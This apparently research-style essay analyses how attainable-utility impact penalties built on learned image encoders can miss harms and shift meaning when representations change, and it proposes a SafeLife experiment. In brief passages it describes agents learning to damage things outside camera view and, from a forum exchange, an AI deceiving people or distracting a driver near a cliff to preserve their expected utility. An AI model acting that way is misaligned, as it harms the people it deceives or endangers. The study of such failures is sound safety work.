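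Filan's impression, though not a settled belief, was that designers would need about as much human input as they would to learn people's values directly, in which case they could do that and skip the impact measure. Krakovna was also uncertain, but thought a separate measure had the advantage that people could inspect the part of the reward meant to keep the agent's impact low. The forum user Vaniver suggested asking people how different two scenarios are, instead of which is better, and training a representation on the answers.

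Together, these replies refute the claim that AUP works under any description with any goals, but not the weaker claim that removing many of an agent's options will change how well the agent can achieve most ordinary goals. How far the weaker claim holds for a particular set of goals needs to be tested.

### What a learned encoder changes

SafeLife provides such a test. Its auxiliary goals depend on the agent's screen, so they are closer to the observation-based goals Turner proposed in 2018 than the gridworlds' random rewards over states were. The encoder also avoids the air-molecule problem, because the shrunken picture leaves out tiny differences and a single code can't store the little variety that remains.

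But it does this by fixing a coarse representation before anyone draws a goal, and that representation is trained to reconstruct pictures accurately, without regard to what people value. Krakovna's condition can therefore fail in two ways. The encoder may group together boards that people value differently, for instance if a green cell and a yellow cell come out equally bright. It may also separate boards that people value equally, such as two views of the same level from different positions.

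The results partly support the weaker claim. Turner and colleagues found that even a random weighting of pixels prevented much of the damage on one task, though none on another. The task reward is a sensible goal with a clear meaning in the game, and an agent that loses its options loses value under it, yet it failed to protect the green cells when used as the auxiliary goal. If attainable utility didn't depend on the description, replacing the encoder's output with the task reward should have made little difference.

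In 2021, Krakovna proposed taking the features from an agent that has learned to carry out tasks for people. A household robot trained this way would need to tell a vase from a table, and the higher layers of its network might represent such differences. Designers could then combine those features into auxiliary goals. Krakovna had not tried this and didn't know how practical it would be. The advantage over random play is that the training tasks carry some information about what people want, though only about the things those tasks involve.

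In SafeLife, researchers could check directly whether an encoder meets the condition, because the side effect score shows which differences between boards matter. They could compare the codes of two boards that are identical except for one green pattern, then the codes of two boards that differ only in where the agent stands. If moving the agent one square changes the code more than destroying the pattern does, the encoder places boards with the same score farther apart than boards with different scores.

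## Kinds of influence that learned features can miss

An encoder could pass that check on SafeLife and still leave out harms that the game doesn't contain. The penalty can miss a harm because the sensors don't record it, the encoder discards it, or the auxiliary agent never learned that anything depends on it. Even a perfect encoder wouldn't help if an action hurts people without changing the agent's own abilities.

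Most of the evidence comes from research on robots and video games, where networks also compress camera images and other programs use the compressed version to plan or judge safety. None of these studies computed an AUP penalty, but they show what encoders discard and how often the discarded information mattered.

### Details too small to affect reconstruction

The reader who asked in 2020 about one death in a large population suspected that the autoencoder wouldn't pick it up. Even if the encoder counted the people in view perfectly, the penalty would be negligible. Training pulls the codes towards a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the code would measure the crowd in units of its usual variation. If crowds vary by about 1,000 people from picture to picture, one death lowers the code by about 0.001. At γ = 0.97, a permanent drop of that size lowers the Q-value by about 0.03,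 and errors in the Q-network would normally be far larger. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.003, and a SafeLife agent's reward for one new cell in a blue square is about a thousand times as large.

Encoders trained to reconstruct images usually fall well short of perfect counting. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *StarWM* that the training signal grows with the area an object covers, whether or not the object affects what happens next. They tested this on world models, which are networks that compress observations and predict how the compressed version changes after each action. A coloured shape appeared on random video backgrounds. The agent's actions changed the shape's form, size and colour, while its position jumped at random. DreamerV3, a world model that learns by reconstruction, stored the useless position almost exactly. After predicting fifteen steps ahead, it had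 lost most of the information about which shape was present.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, studied a game whose outcome depends on one small object, the ball. They trained five kinds of agent on Pong, froze each agent's world model and let a separate controller play inside it. In DreamerV3's predictions the ball disappeared, and in another model's it reversed direction for no reason. They also trained new players entirely inside the frozen models and tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. Four of the five scored more than 29 points below the original agents.

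To fix this, they retrained the models with an extra penalty for errors on the ball's pixels, averaged over the ball so that the penalty did not depend on its size. The table gives the scores of players trained inside the resulting models.

| World model | Ordinary training | Extra weight on the ball |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
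| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Lu and colleagues tuned the strength of the extra penalty on the same test, with three training runs per setting. The remedy also required a person to decide that the ball mattered, whereas AUP is mainly useful when designers can't list every small thing that matters.

Other encoders have trouble with small objects too. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared pre-training methods across Atari games whose objects range from one or two pixels to a few hundred. Networks that learned by filling in hidden patches of the screen did worse than the alternatives in games with small objects and better in games with large ones. According to *TOGBench* (2026), an object less than about 8 pixels across may not get its own cell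 in image generators that work on a compressed grid.

Like the lamp's battery, a small object can still affect the penalty if something large depends on it. A fuse covers a few pixels, but pulling it darkens the whole room. The penalty therefore protects small things in proportion to how much large things depend on them. This doesn't protect one stranger in a crowd, who controls almost nothing that fills the screen. The protection is also unreliable where it should apply. World models like those in the Pong study typically learn to predict the score as well as the picture, and the ball decides every point, yet the study's models still got the ball wrong.

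### Effects far from the agent

Turner told the same reader that distance was likely to be a bigger problem. If a robot that roams freely does something drastic a mile away, the change may not appear in any of its auxiliary values. Turner and colleagues also list distant effects as an open challenge in their paper. SafeLife hardly tests this, because the agent's window covers 92 percent of a standard board.

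How much distance weakens the penalty depends on the discount factor. Suppose that an action affects only something remote, and that k steps must pass before the effect can change any feature the agent could collect. Until then, every plan earns the same reward whether the agent acted or waited. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

$$\left|Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing)\right| \le \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

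At γ = 0.97, the limit is about 32 for an effect that arrives on the next step, 1.6 for one that takes a hundred steps and 0.08 for one that takes two hundred. A robot that covers a metre per step needs about 1,600 steps to walk a mile, so the limit for an effect a mile away is far too small to matter. At the γ of 0.996 used in the 2019 experiments, the limit at that distance would be about 0.4, out of a maximum of 250.

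The penalty depends on how many steps pass before a feature changes, which may have little to do with physical distance. If the robot wrecks a power station a mile away, its lamp goes out at once, and the penalty can be as large as for destroying the lamp's battery. If it floods a house that it never visits or needs, no feature ever changes, so the penalty is zero for every discount factor.

One forum commenter suggested simulating a stretch of inaction after the action and comparing the codes at the end, much as the 2019 gridworld agent did with its Q-values. That would give slow effects time to appear, but it would require a model of the world and would not help in the case of the flooded house.

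Training can teach an agent to cause damage that its learned features miss. If the agent can earn the same reward by damaging something in or out of view, the penalty makes training favour the damage out of view. A cleaning robot might learn to push rubble over a ledge, where its camera can't record what the rubble lands on.

### Things the sensors do not record

No encoder can detect the poisonous gas in Krakovna's example from a camera image, because the image contains no information about it. Roboticists have tested this situation with latent safety filters, described in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). The filter uses a world model to estimate how close the robot would come to failure from each situation even if it did its best to stay safe. When the robot's ordinary controller proposes an action that scores badly on this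 measure, the filter substitutes a safer one.

The filter's score, like the values in an AUP penalty, is an optimal value computed over learned features. The main difference is that people label examples of failure for the filter. If a filter misses a hazard despite those labels, there is little reason to expect an auxiliary goal without labels to catch it.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With an infrared camera and an ordinary one, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it left the pan on the hotplate in 85 percent of trials. The ordinary images removed about 22 percent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheating, compared with 80 percent for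 infrared. A classifier using the ordinary images was still right 87 percent of the time, because the wax was at a safe temperature most of the time. A designer who checked only accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

Kim and colleagues also trained a model that received only ordinary pictures but had to predict the infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan every time, though at widely varying temperatures, because the pictures still showed little about how hot the wax was. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not when the danger was near. This is mildly encouraging for AUP because the penalty compares an action with doing nothing, so learning which way the action pushes a hidden quantity may be enough. But the auxiliary reward would have to depend on that quantity during training, so somebody would have to install the sensor and include its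 readings.

In another experiment, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Its camera could not record the contents, but it could record a later spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor, the model made that mistake once. An AUP agent with the same camera would have to assign the same penalty to tilting either bottle, probably one too low for the full bottle and too high for the empty one.

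Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, worked out when a missing quantity can be recovered. Let m be the quantity that the encoder keeps, h the hidden one that it drops and u the robot's control. In their example, the two quantities change over time at the rates

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = c\,h + u, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = b\,m - a\,h$$

If c isn't zero, h affects m, and a program can infer h from how m changes, although a small c magnifies any measurement error. If c is zero, h doesn't affect m and can't be inferred from it. In that case, the risk depends on a. When a is positive and m stays within limits, h does too, and designers can allow for it with a fixed safety margin. When a is negative, h can grow without limit. For this case, Mootz and colleagues construct two runs with identical m and u, in which safety stays constant in one and falls without limit in the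 other. No monitor that reads only m and u can tell the runs apart, and the model's prediction error is zero throughout.

AUP is in a weaker position than the filter here because a margin has to be measured against some definition of safety, and AUP doesn't have one. If c is zero, the hidden quantity h never changes a reward, so the penalty for affecting it is zero whether it grows, fades or levels off. If c isn't zero, the penalty depends on how strongly h affects m, not on how much harm h does.

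A gas that doesn't affect the robot corresponds to c = 0 until somebody within the camera's view collapses. Some hidden things leave earlier traces. In *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), a robot with a thermal camera could find a buried object from the heat the object conducted to the surface. If there is no trace, changing the encoder won't help. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) formally separates information the encoder dropped from information the observation lacked, and shows that a second encoder can recover only the first kind. A better encoder could therefore capture the Pong ball, but designers would need to add a gas detector to detect the gas.

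### Situations that random play never reached

The SafeLife encoder learned from 100,000 steps of random play with nine possible actions. Any particular sequence of five actions has one chance in 59,049, so it probably occurred once or twice. A particular sequence of ten has one chance in about 3.5 billion. Many different sequences can lead to similar boards, so a given kind of board is more likely than these odds suggest. Even so, the encoder will have received few examples of anything that takes sustained skill to bring about, so its training does little to determine its output for such scenes.

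In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data from a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden region. The model predicted that a car driving into the region would jump to a safe spot outside. The region therefore appears harmless in a safety value computed from such predictions.

In another test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41 percent of the time with no filter and 30 percent with an ordinary latent filter. A filter that also treated uncertain predictions as dangerous reduced this to 20 percent, but it overrode the controller on 38 percent of steps instead of 7 percent, and the arm ran out of time in 8 percent of attempts instead of 1 percent.

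Unfamiliar scenes can get familiar-looking codes, which makes the problem hard to detect. In another car simulation by Seo and colleagues, checking whether the code looked unusual caught 56 percent of the unsafe states. Checking how much several networks' predictions of the next code differed caught 95 percent, because predictions tend to differ where the networks lack data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a check that works during operation, comparing each predicted code with the one the robot then observes and making the filter stricter when they differ. The AUP experiments had neither safeguard, and the penalty used the frozen Q-network's estimates without checking them.

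An unfamiliar harm may still lower the value of familiar features. An agent that has never seen an explosion may have learned that losing its tools makes its auxiliary goal harder, which helps if the network recognizes the aftermath as a loss of tools. This protection fails when the aftermath looks ordinary. A strange scene may also produce a very inaccurate Q-value and, by accident, a large penalty. The random projection of pixels gives a sensible reward for any picture without learning from examples, though its Q-network still has to generalize.

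### Other people's ability to pursue their goals

Suppose a robot's only feature records whether a door is open, and the robot changes the door's passcode. It knows the new code, so it can open and close the door exactly as before, and the penalty is zero even though everyone else is locked out. Better cameras, more features or more exploration wouldn't change this, because every Q-value in the penalty measures only what the robot can do. Turner and colleagues state that they neither assume nor model the presence of another agent.

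The penalty can discourage the agent from gaining abilities at people's expense, but it does little to stop the agent from destroying abilities that it has no use for. If there is one key and the robot takes it, the robot can open the door sooner than if it had waited, so the penalty is above zero, although it may be small with a one-step comparison. But if the robot has its own key and melts down the spare, its abilities don't change.

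People's abilities do affect the penalty when the agent relies on them. A robot that needs a technician to replace its battery loses attainable value if it locks the technician out, as long as its Q-network has learned that battery replacement depends on the technician. This protection weakens as the agent becomes more self-sufficient, which is when people would most want it.

### What the training objective keeps

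The correlated-values hypothesis is a reply to much of this list, because a harm that the encoder doesn't record may still lower the value of what it does record. The SafeLife results give this reply some support. It is most convincing for harms that destroy something many plans need, such as energy, tools or room to move.

An experiment from a different field shows how this can work and where it fails. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, studied joint-embedding predictive architectures, in which an encoder learns by predicting the code of the next observation instead of its pixels. Their pictures contained zero to eight objects. All objects in an episode had the same shape and colour, their positions changed at random every step, and the two actions added or removed an object. The reward was 1 for one particular count and 0 otherwise.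 They trained the encoder with different objectives, then used a separate decoder to test what information the codes still contained.

| Training objective | What the codes kept |
|---|---|
| Predict the next code and the reward | Nine clusters, one per count; no shape, colour or position |
| Predict the next code and 256 fixed random blends of the pixels | Position, with some colour and shape; no grouping by count |
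| Predict the reward only | Roughly three groups of counts |
| Predict the next code only | Nothing; every picture got nearly the same code |

The reward distinguishes only two cases, but the codes in the first row distinguish all nine counts. Two counts with the same reward now can be different numbers of actions away from the rewarded count, so an encoder that has to predict both rewards and consequences must give them different codes. Yu and colleagues prove that this always holds in a deterministic world with perfect training. The lamp goal protects the battery through the same mechanism. Shape, colour and position disappeared because no future reward depended on them. The theorem doesn't require such details to disappear, and the plots come from the points in training when the clusters were tightest, so the separation may look cleaner than it usually was.

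Moving between two situations may not be penalized even if the code distinguishes them. If the rewarded count were four, rooms with three and five objects would each be one step from the reward and have the same value. An accident that turned five objects into three would change the code but not what the agent could attain.

A prediction objective can also favor features that the agent can't influence. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), an encoder learned from scenes with two balls, only one of which the agent controlled, and an extra training term prevented the codes from collapsing. Distances between codes correlated with the position of the other ball (0.40) but not with that of the controlled ball (−0.0008). The codes may still have contained some information about the controlled ball, but if an auxiliary goal depended mostly on an object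 that the agent couldn't move, the penalty would be close to zero for almost everything the agent did.

These results fit an account in which the values of different goals are correlated only to the extent that the goals depend on the same things. In the cases of the stranger in the crowd, the flooded house and the melted key, nothing that the agent's features record depends on the loss.

### An experiment on the penalty itself

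SafeLife could supply a direct test, since its score already records which changes count as damage. Each level would offer two routes to the same reward, one of which destroys a marked pattern. Different sets of levels would vary one thing at a time:

- the size of the pattern, from one cell to sixteen;
- its distance from the agent, on boards much larger than the 25-cell window;
- its visibility, using a colour that vanishes when the screen is shrunk to brightness values;
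- its familiarity, by leaving that kind of pattern out of the random-play levels;
- who needs it, by adding a scripted second character that uses it.

In half the levels of each set, something that fills much of the screen would depend on the pattern, and in the other half nothing would. If values are correlated across goals in general, the penalty should discourage the damaging route in both halves. If the correlation comes only from shared dependence, the penalty should discourage that route only in the first half.

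The experimenters would log the change in the code, the gap in Q-values and the route the trained agent takes. They could also adapt a measure from Mootz and colleagues, who group similar codes and actions and calculate the share of safe actions grouped with a dangerous one. Of the three designs Mootz and colleagues compared in a simulated navigation task, a separate encoder trained on safety labels had the lowest share, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions. On boards small enough to solve exactly, comparing the network's gaps with the true ones would separate errors due to what the encoder dropped from errors due to what the Q-network failed to learn.

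Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The first is an auxiliary goal that rewards the marked pattern directly, to confirm that the penalty can protect it. The second pairs each feature with its negative, so that a failure caused by the feature's sign isn't mistaken for a failure to represent the pattern. Because AUP's results in 2020 varied so much between sets of levels, each condition would need many sets. λ would also need to be adjusted so that all the agents earn about the same reward.

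## What happens when the representation changes

All the failures so far can happen even if the encoder, the agent and the world stay as they were in training. They won't all stay the same for a robot that works for years. Its surroundings can change while its encoder stays frozen, or its designers can retrain the encoder. The robot can also learn finer concepts than the encoder's, and then act on distinctions that the penalty cannot express. Each change breaks the penalty in a different way, and fixing one problem can make another worse.

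### A frozen encoder in a new world

If a factory robot moves to a new hall, its encoder still turns every picture into a code, even though it trained only on pictures of the old hall.

The code of the simple linear autoencoder described earlier measures how far a frame lies from the average along one line. If brighter lighting adds the same amount to every code, the penalty doesn't change, because the reward rises equally under every plan and the increase cancels when the penalty subtracts one Q-value from another. A camera with twice the contrast doubles every change in the code, which doubles the penalty. If a new machine changes only pixels that have no weight in the code, smashing it adds no penalty unless something else in the code depends on the machine.

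Deep encoders are harder to predict. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) argues that a variational autoencoder tends to filter out anything that varied little in its training data, and that its decoder fills in what was typical of that data instead. If every floor in the old hall was dry, the encoder might give a flooded floor the code of a dry one. According to the paper, the encoder may also behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, so even this filtering isn't dependable.

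In SafeLife, the program doesn't use the encoder after the Q-network has finished learning, so wrong codes can do harm only during that learning. If the world changes later, the frozen Q-network receives the unfamiliar inputs. The weaker results with more levels may therefore be due to a Q-network with too little experience of each level, as well as to the limits of a one-number code.

Designers can try to detect unfamiliar scenes. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) trained world models on data from random actions and used a separate autoencoder to flag predicted states that it reconstructed badly. An AUP agent's autoencoder already has a decoder, so adding this check would take little extra work. However, the decoder probably reconstructs even familiar frames badly from one number, so the check would catch only drastic changes.

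### Old weights on new features

Retraining the encoder changes what the weights refer to. Suppose the old features were the lamp and the vase, in that order, and the auxiliary goal has weights (1, 0), so it rewards the lamp. If the new encoder puts the vase first, the same weights reward the vase. With the earlier numbers, the penalty for destroying the battery falls from 8.1 to 0, and the penalty for breaking the vase rises from 0 to 9. Both penalties change without any edit to the goal or any error message.

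The scale can change as well. If every code doubles, every gap in Q-values doubles, and a λ of 0.1 acts like 0.2. Autoencoder training limits this, because the KL term pulls the codes towards a standard spread. In the linear case, the code's standard deviation works out as

$$\sqrt{1-\sigma^2/v}$$

where v is the variance along the feature's direction and σ² is the average variance in the directions left out. A strong feature has a standard deviation close to 1. A feature with only a third more variance than the average of the rest has one of 0.5. The scale could therefore double if the old feature was weak and the new one is strong.

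A designer who checked only the overall spread of the codes after retraining could miss a change in what they mean. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with world models, points out that two latent spaces can have similarly well-behaved distributions but preserve very different relationships between states.

Independently trained agents develop incompatible codes. *R3L* (2024) reports that agents trained with different random seeds have such different latent representations that one agent's encoder doesn't work with another's controller, the part of the network that chooses actions. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, compared the codes that separately trained encoders gave to matching frames of two simple video games. The codes' average cosine similarity was between 0.23 and 0.30,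 where 1 means two codes point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

The SafeLife experiments avoided this problem by training the encoder once. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) contrasts such pre-trained encoders with ones that learn alongside the agent. In joint training, the code for a given screen can change at every update, so a goal defined by fixed weights on that code would keep changing throughout training.

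### Why retraining may not recover the same features

Even with unlimited data, a new training run may not recover the old features. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for data generated by several independent hidden quantities. Any such set of quantities can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that each new feature depends on all the old ones, without changing the features' distribution or the pictures they produce. A method that learns only from pictures therefore can't identify the original features.

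Suppose the lamp's brightness L and the vase's height K vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Define two new features:

$$A = \frac{L+K}{\sqrt2}, \qquad B = \frac{L-K}{\sqrt2}$$

A and B are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder that undoes the mixing rebuilds exactly the same pictures, so both pairs get the same training score. The weights (1, 0) now reward the lamp and the vase equally.

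The remix also changes which goals designers are likely to draw. Rewarding the vase alone now requires weights of 0.71 on A and −0.71 on B. The SafeLife rule draws only weights between 0 and 1, so it can't produce that goal, although it could come arbitrarily close with the old features.

The theorem applies only when there is more than one feature. If a single feature follows a standard normal distribution, the only continuous one-to-one change that preserves the distribution is reversing the feature's sign. This favours SafeLife's one-feature default, but a retrained network can still learn an entirely different feature.

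Real training also has built-in biases that the theorem leaves out, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. The linear autoencoder, for instance, recovers the principal components rather than an arbitrary mixture. To test how much such biases help, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image datasets and fifty random seeds per setting. Seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and without labels the researchers couldn't identify the runs that had separated the underlying quantities well. Designers who wanted the lamp feature back would therefore need labelled pictures of lamps to recognize it.

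### How many features reappear

The most detailed measurements come from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study language models. A sparse autoencoder has far more features than the SafeLife encoders, often tens of thousands, but only a few are active for each input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

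*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 runs in a similar way, using the same threshold. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared autoencoders of three sizes.

| Study | Language model | Number of features | Share that match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
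| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini | 32,768 | 54.5% |

The studies differ in their models and matching rules, so comparisons between rows from different papers are rough. Within each study that varied the size, agreement was lower for larger autoencoders. This is mildly encouraging for AUP, whose encoders have few features. But Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, used the same data in every run, whereas a robot's encoder is usually retrained because the data have changed.

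Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 percent. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction. The unstable ones were active on 0.18 percent of words or word fragments, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. If the pattern holds for robots, a goal built on common features should survive retraining fairly well, and a feature for something rare, such as a fire, would be more likely to disappear.

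The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They recovered the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, but different runs found similar planes. Similarly, remixing the lamp and vase features into A and B removes the individual features, but a suitable set of weights can still recover them.

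Better training can also make features more repeatable. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder weights, which made separate runs learn more similar features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often, without making reconstruction noticeably worse.

### When the agent's concepts outgrow the encoder's

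The penalty can also change while the encoder and its weights stay the same, because the agent learns more. Suppose the earlier vase goal gives its reward whenever the camera shows a standing vase. At γ = 0.9, breaking the vase has a penalty of 9. If the robot then learns to glue the vase back together in one step, breaking it loses only one step of reward, and the penalty falls to 0.9. The glued vase leaks, but the feature only distinguishes standing vases from broken ones, even though the robot can tell whole, glued and broken vases apart.

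*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem. Designers may define an agent's goal in terms of the ontology it has at the time. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In one example, an agent that uses classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or clearly defined objects.

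Designers could avoid the crisis by defining goals over what the agent senses, since the possible sensor readings stay the same when the theory changes. Turner's 2018 proposal and the SafeLife encoder both do this. De Blanc rejects the approach because people care about the world, and a sensor reading is only a stand-in that the agent might manipulate. His objection has less force against AUP, which never rewards the agent for pursuing its auxiliary goals. But the penalty still measures too little, as the glued vase shows.

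De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. For each state x in the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state y in the old one. (This φ is unrelated to the weights φ_i.) The new goal is the average of the old one under those probabilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_y \phi(y\mid x)\,U_{\text{old}}(y)$$

A search program looks for φ and a second map in the opposite direction that together make the two models' predictions agree. If the program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when it starts from a state in the old model, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

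De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten searches matched each end with the old end on the same side, the second square with the old second and the fourth with the old third, and split the middle square about equally between the old second and third. The goal of standing at the right end carried over unchanged. If the goal had been to stand on the old second square, the five new squares would have been worth about 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.

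Designers could translate each auxiliary reward in the same way and then relearn its Q-values. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies, which rules out a game as large as SafeLife. The map also can only spread old rewards over new states. It could treat the glued vase as whole, broken or something in between, but the old goal assigns no value to holding water, so the map can't add one.

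### Concepts that are sure to carry over

Some concepts are safer than others when the representation changes. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one model's concept must be a function of another model's concepts, and so can always be translated. They assume that the models make the same predictions about some set of observations, and that each model's concepts fully explain how those observations are related. Under these assumptions, translation is guaranteed if and only if each observation alone is enough to determine the concept. The result holds approximately when these conditions hold approximately.

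Their example of such a concept is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be worked out from any large chunk of the gas, and once it is known, one chunk gives no further information about another. De Blanc's temperature goal is therefore less fragile than it looks, provided the old and new physics agree about the chunks.

The theorem may be less useful for screen features. The identity of a SafeLife level comes close to meeting the theorem's condition, because many separate patches of wall would reveal which level it is. A small green pattern doesn't meet the condition, because only its own patch shows it. The guarantee therefore favours features that identify the level, which are useless for the penalty, over features that protect a particular pattern. A feature for the pattern may still carry over, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

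### Goals that refer to nothing

People in an ontological crisis tend to notice it. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), recalls going through one and being unsure what was a big deal until it ended. Turner attributes this uncertainty about impact to no longer knowing whether anything is worth attaining. An AUP agent has no such uncertainty, because the weighted sum of the features is always a number and gives an equally definite penalty whether or not the features still mean anything.

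In a comment on the post, John Wentworth raised a deeper problem. A person's utility is a function of variables in that person's model of the world, and those variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and want them to be happy. An agent that avoids impact could preserve either these people's ability to expect happy ghosts or their ability to make ghosts happy. Preserving the ability to expect happy ghosts rewards deception, because a person who is misled about ghosts can expect to do very well. Preserving the ability to make ghosts happy has no clear meaning if there are no ghosts. Turner agreed and added the case of a clever AI that distracts someone who is about to realize that they are driving towards a cliff, because the realization would lower their estimate of what they can attain.

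A learned feature can track something that, like the ghosts, does not exist. If green patterns happened to appear only in levels with dark walls, the code might track the two together as one quantity. On a new level with dark walls and no green cells, the code would still have a value, but the combined quantity would no longer exist.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, suggested that people get through such crises by going back to the needs their concepts served. For example, American law once gave a landowner everything above the land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress made the airways public, because otherwise every long flight would have involved countless trespasses. Turner liked the idea but was puzzled by how people could judge which new concepts serve their values if those values are undefined during the crisis.

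Auxiliary goals don't come from underlying needs that could be used to redefine them, so designers could discard the old goals and draw new ones from the new encoder. That may be reasonable for goals that were random to begin with. But if designers have already tuned λ and tested an agent with one set of goals, their evidence that those goals protect anything wouldn't apply to the new ones. They would have to repeat the tests or find a way to keep the old goals.

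### Freezing everything

Keeping the encoder, the weights and the Q-networks fixed preserves the meaning of the goals and the scale of the penalty, but the Q-networks then reflect only the agent's old abilities. After the robot learns to use glue, a frozen Q-network can still give a penalty of 9 for breaking the vase, which happens to suit people who want a vase that holds water. But the network would also fail to account for new abilities, such as operating a crane, and its estimates would get worse as the robot's surroundings changed.

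Companies face a similar choice when they retrain the models that turn products or documents into lists of numbers. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) explains that other teams build models on those numbers, so the company must either keep every old version running or make all teams retrain. According to *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025), limited capacity typically forces companies to retire older versions.

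### Relearning the Q-networks

Designers could instead keep the old encoder and weights and retrain the Q-networks. This would correct their estimates for new surroundings and abilities, but it would require repeating the auxiliary training for every goal. It would not help with scenes that the encoder represents incorrectly. It would also lower the penalty for breaking the vase from 9 to 0.9, because that is the correct penalty for a goal that doesn't distinguish a glued vase from a whole one.

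When the encoder changes, relearning the Q-network is necessary but not enough. If the weights (1, 0) now refer to the vase, a new Q-network will learn to predict the vase reward, perhaps very accurately. Its prediction error would measure how well it had learned that goal, but would not show that the goal had changed.

### Fitting a map to the old reward

The remaining option is to express the old goal in terms of the new features. Designers would run both encoders on the same N frames and find the weights w and constant b that minimize

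$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\phi_i\cdot E_{\text{old}}(s_j) - w\cdot E_{\text{new}}(s_j) - b\Big)^2$$

They would then train a new Q-network on the reward w·E_new(s) + b. In the remixed example, the weights (0.71, 0.71) on A and B recover the lamp exactly. A linear map also corrects changes in order, sign and scale, but it can't restore information the new encoder has dropped. The leftover error measures how much of the old reward is missing.

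Such maps often work well in practice. Ricciardi and colleagues connected one agent's encoder to another agent's controller. In a driving game, the average score was 175 without a map and 822 with one fitted on matching frames, close to the score of agents trained as a whole. In a moon-landing game, the map raised the score from −413 to 19, but a normally trained agent scored 221. The mapped codes were very similar to the originals in both games, so they suspect that landing is sensitive to even small mismatches. They also warn that a linear map may fail when the two settings differ greatly, and that matching frames are hard to collect in highly random environments.

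In search engines, *Drift-Adapter* (2025) maps queries from a new model into the old model's format and recovers 95 to 99 percent of the search quality that converting every document would give. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that such a map should be compared with keeping the old model. In its tests, its own version of one such map did worse than the old model for all 14 pairs of models. AUP designers should make the same comparison. If the old encoder still runs and still reads the scene correctly, it gives the old reward exactly, and a map can only be worse. A map is useful when the old encoder must be replaced, for instance because the robot is getting a new camera, and designers can record matching frames before the switch.

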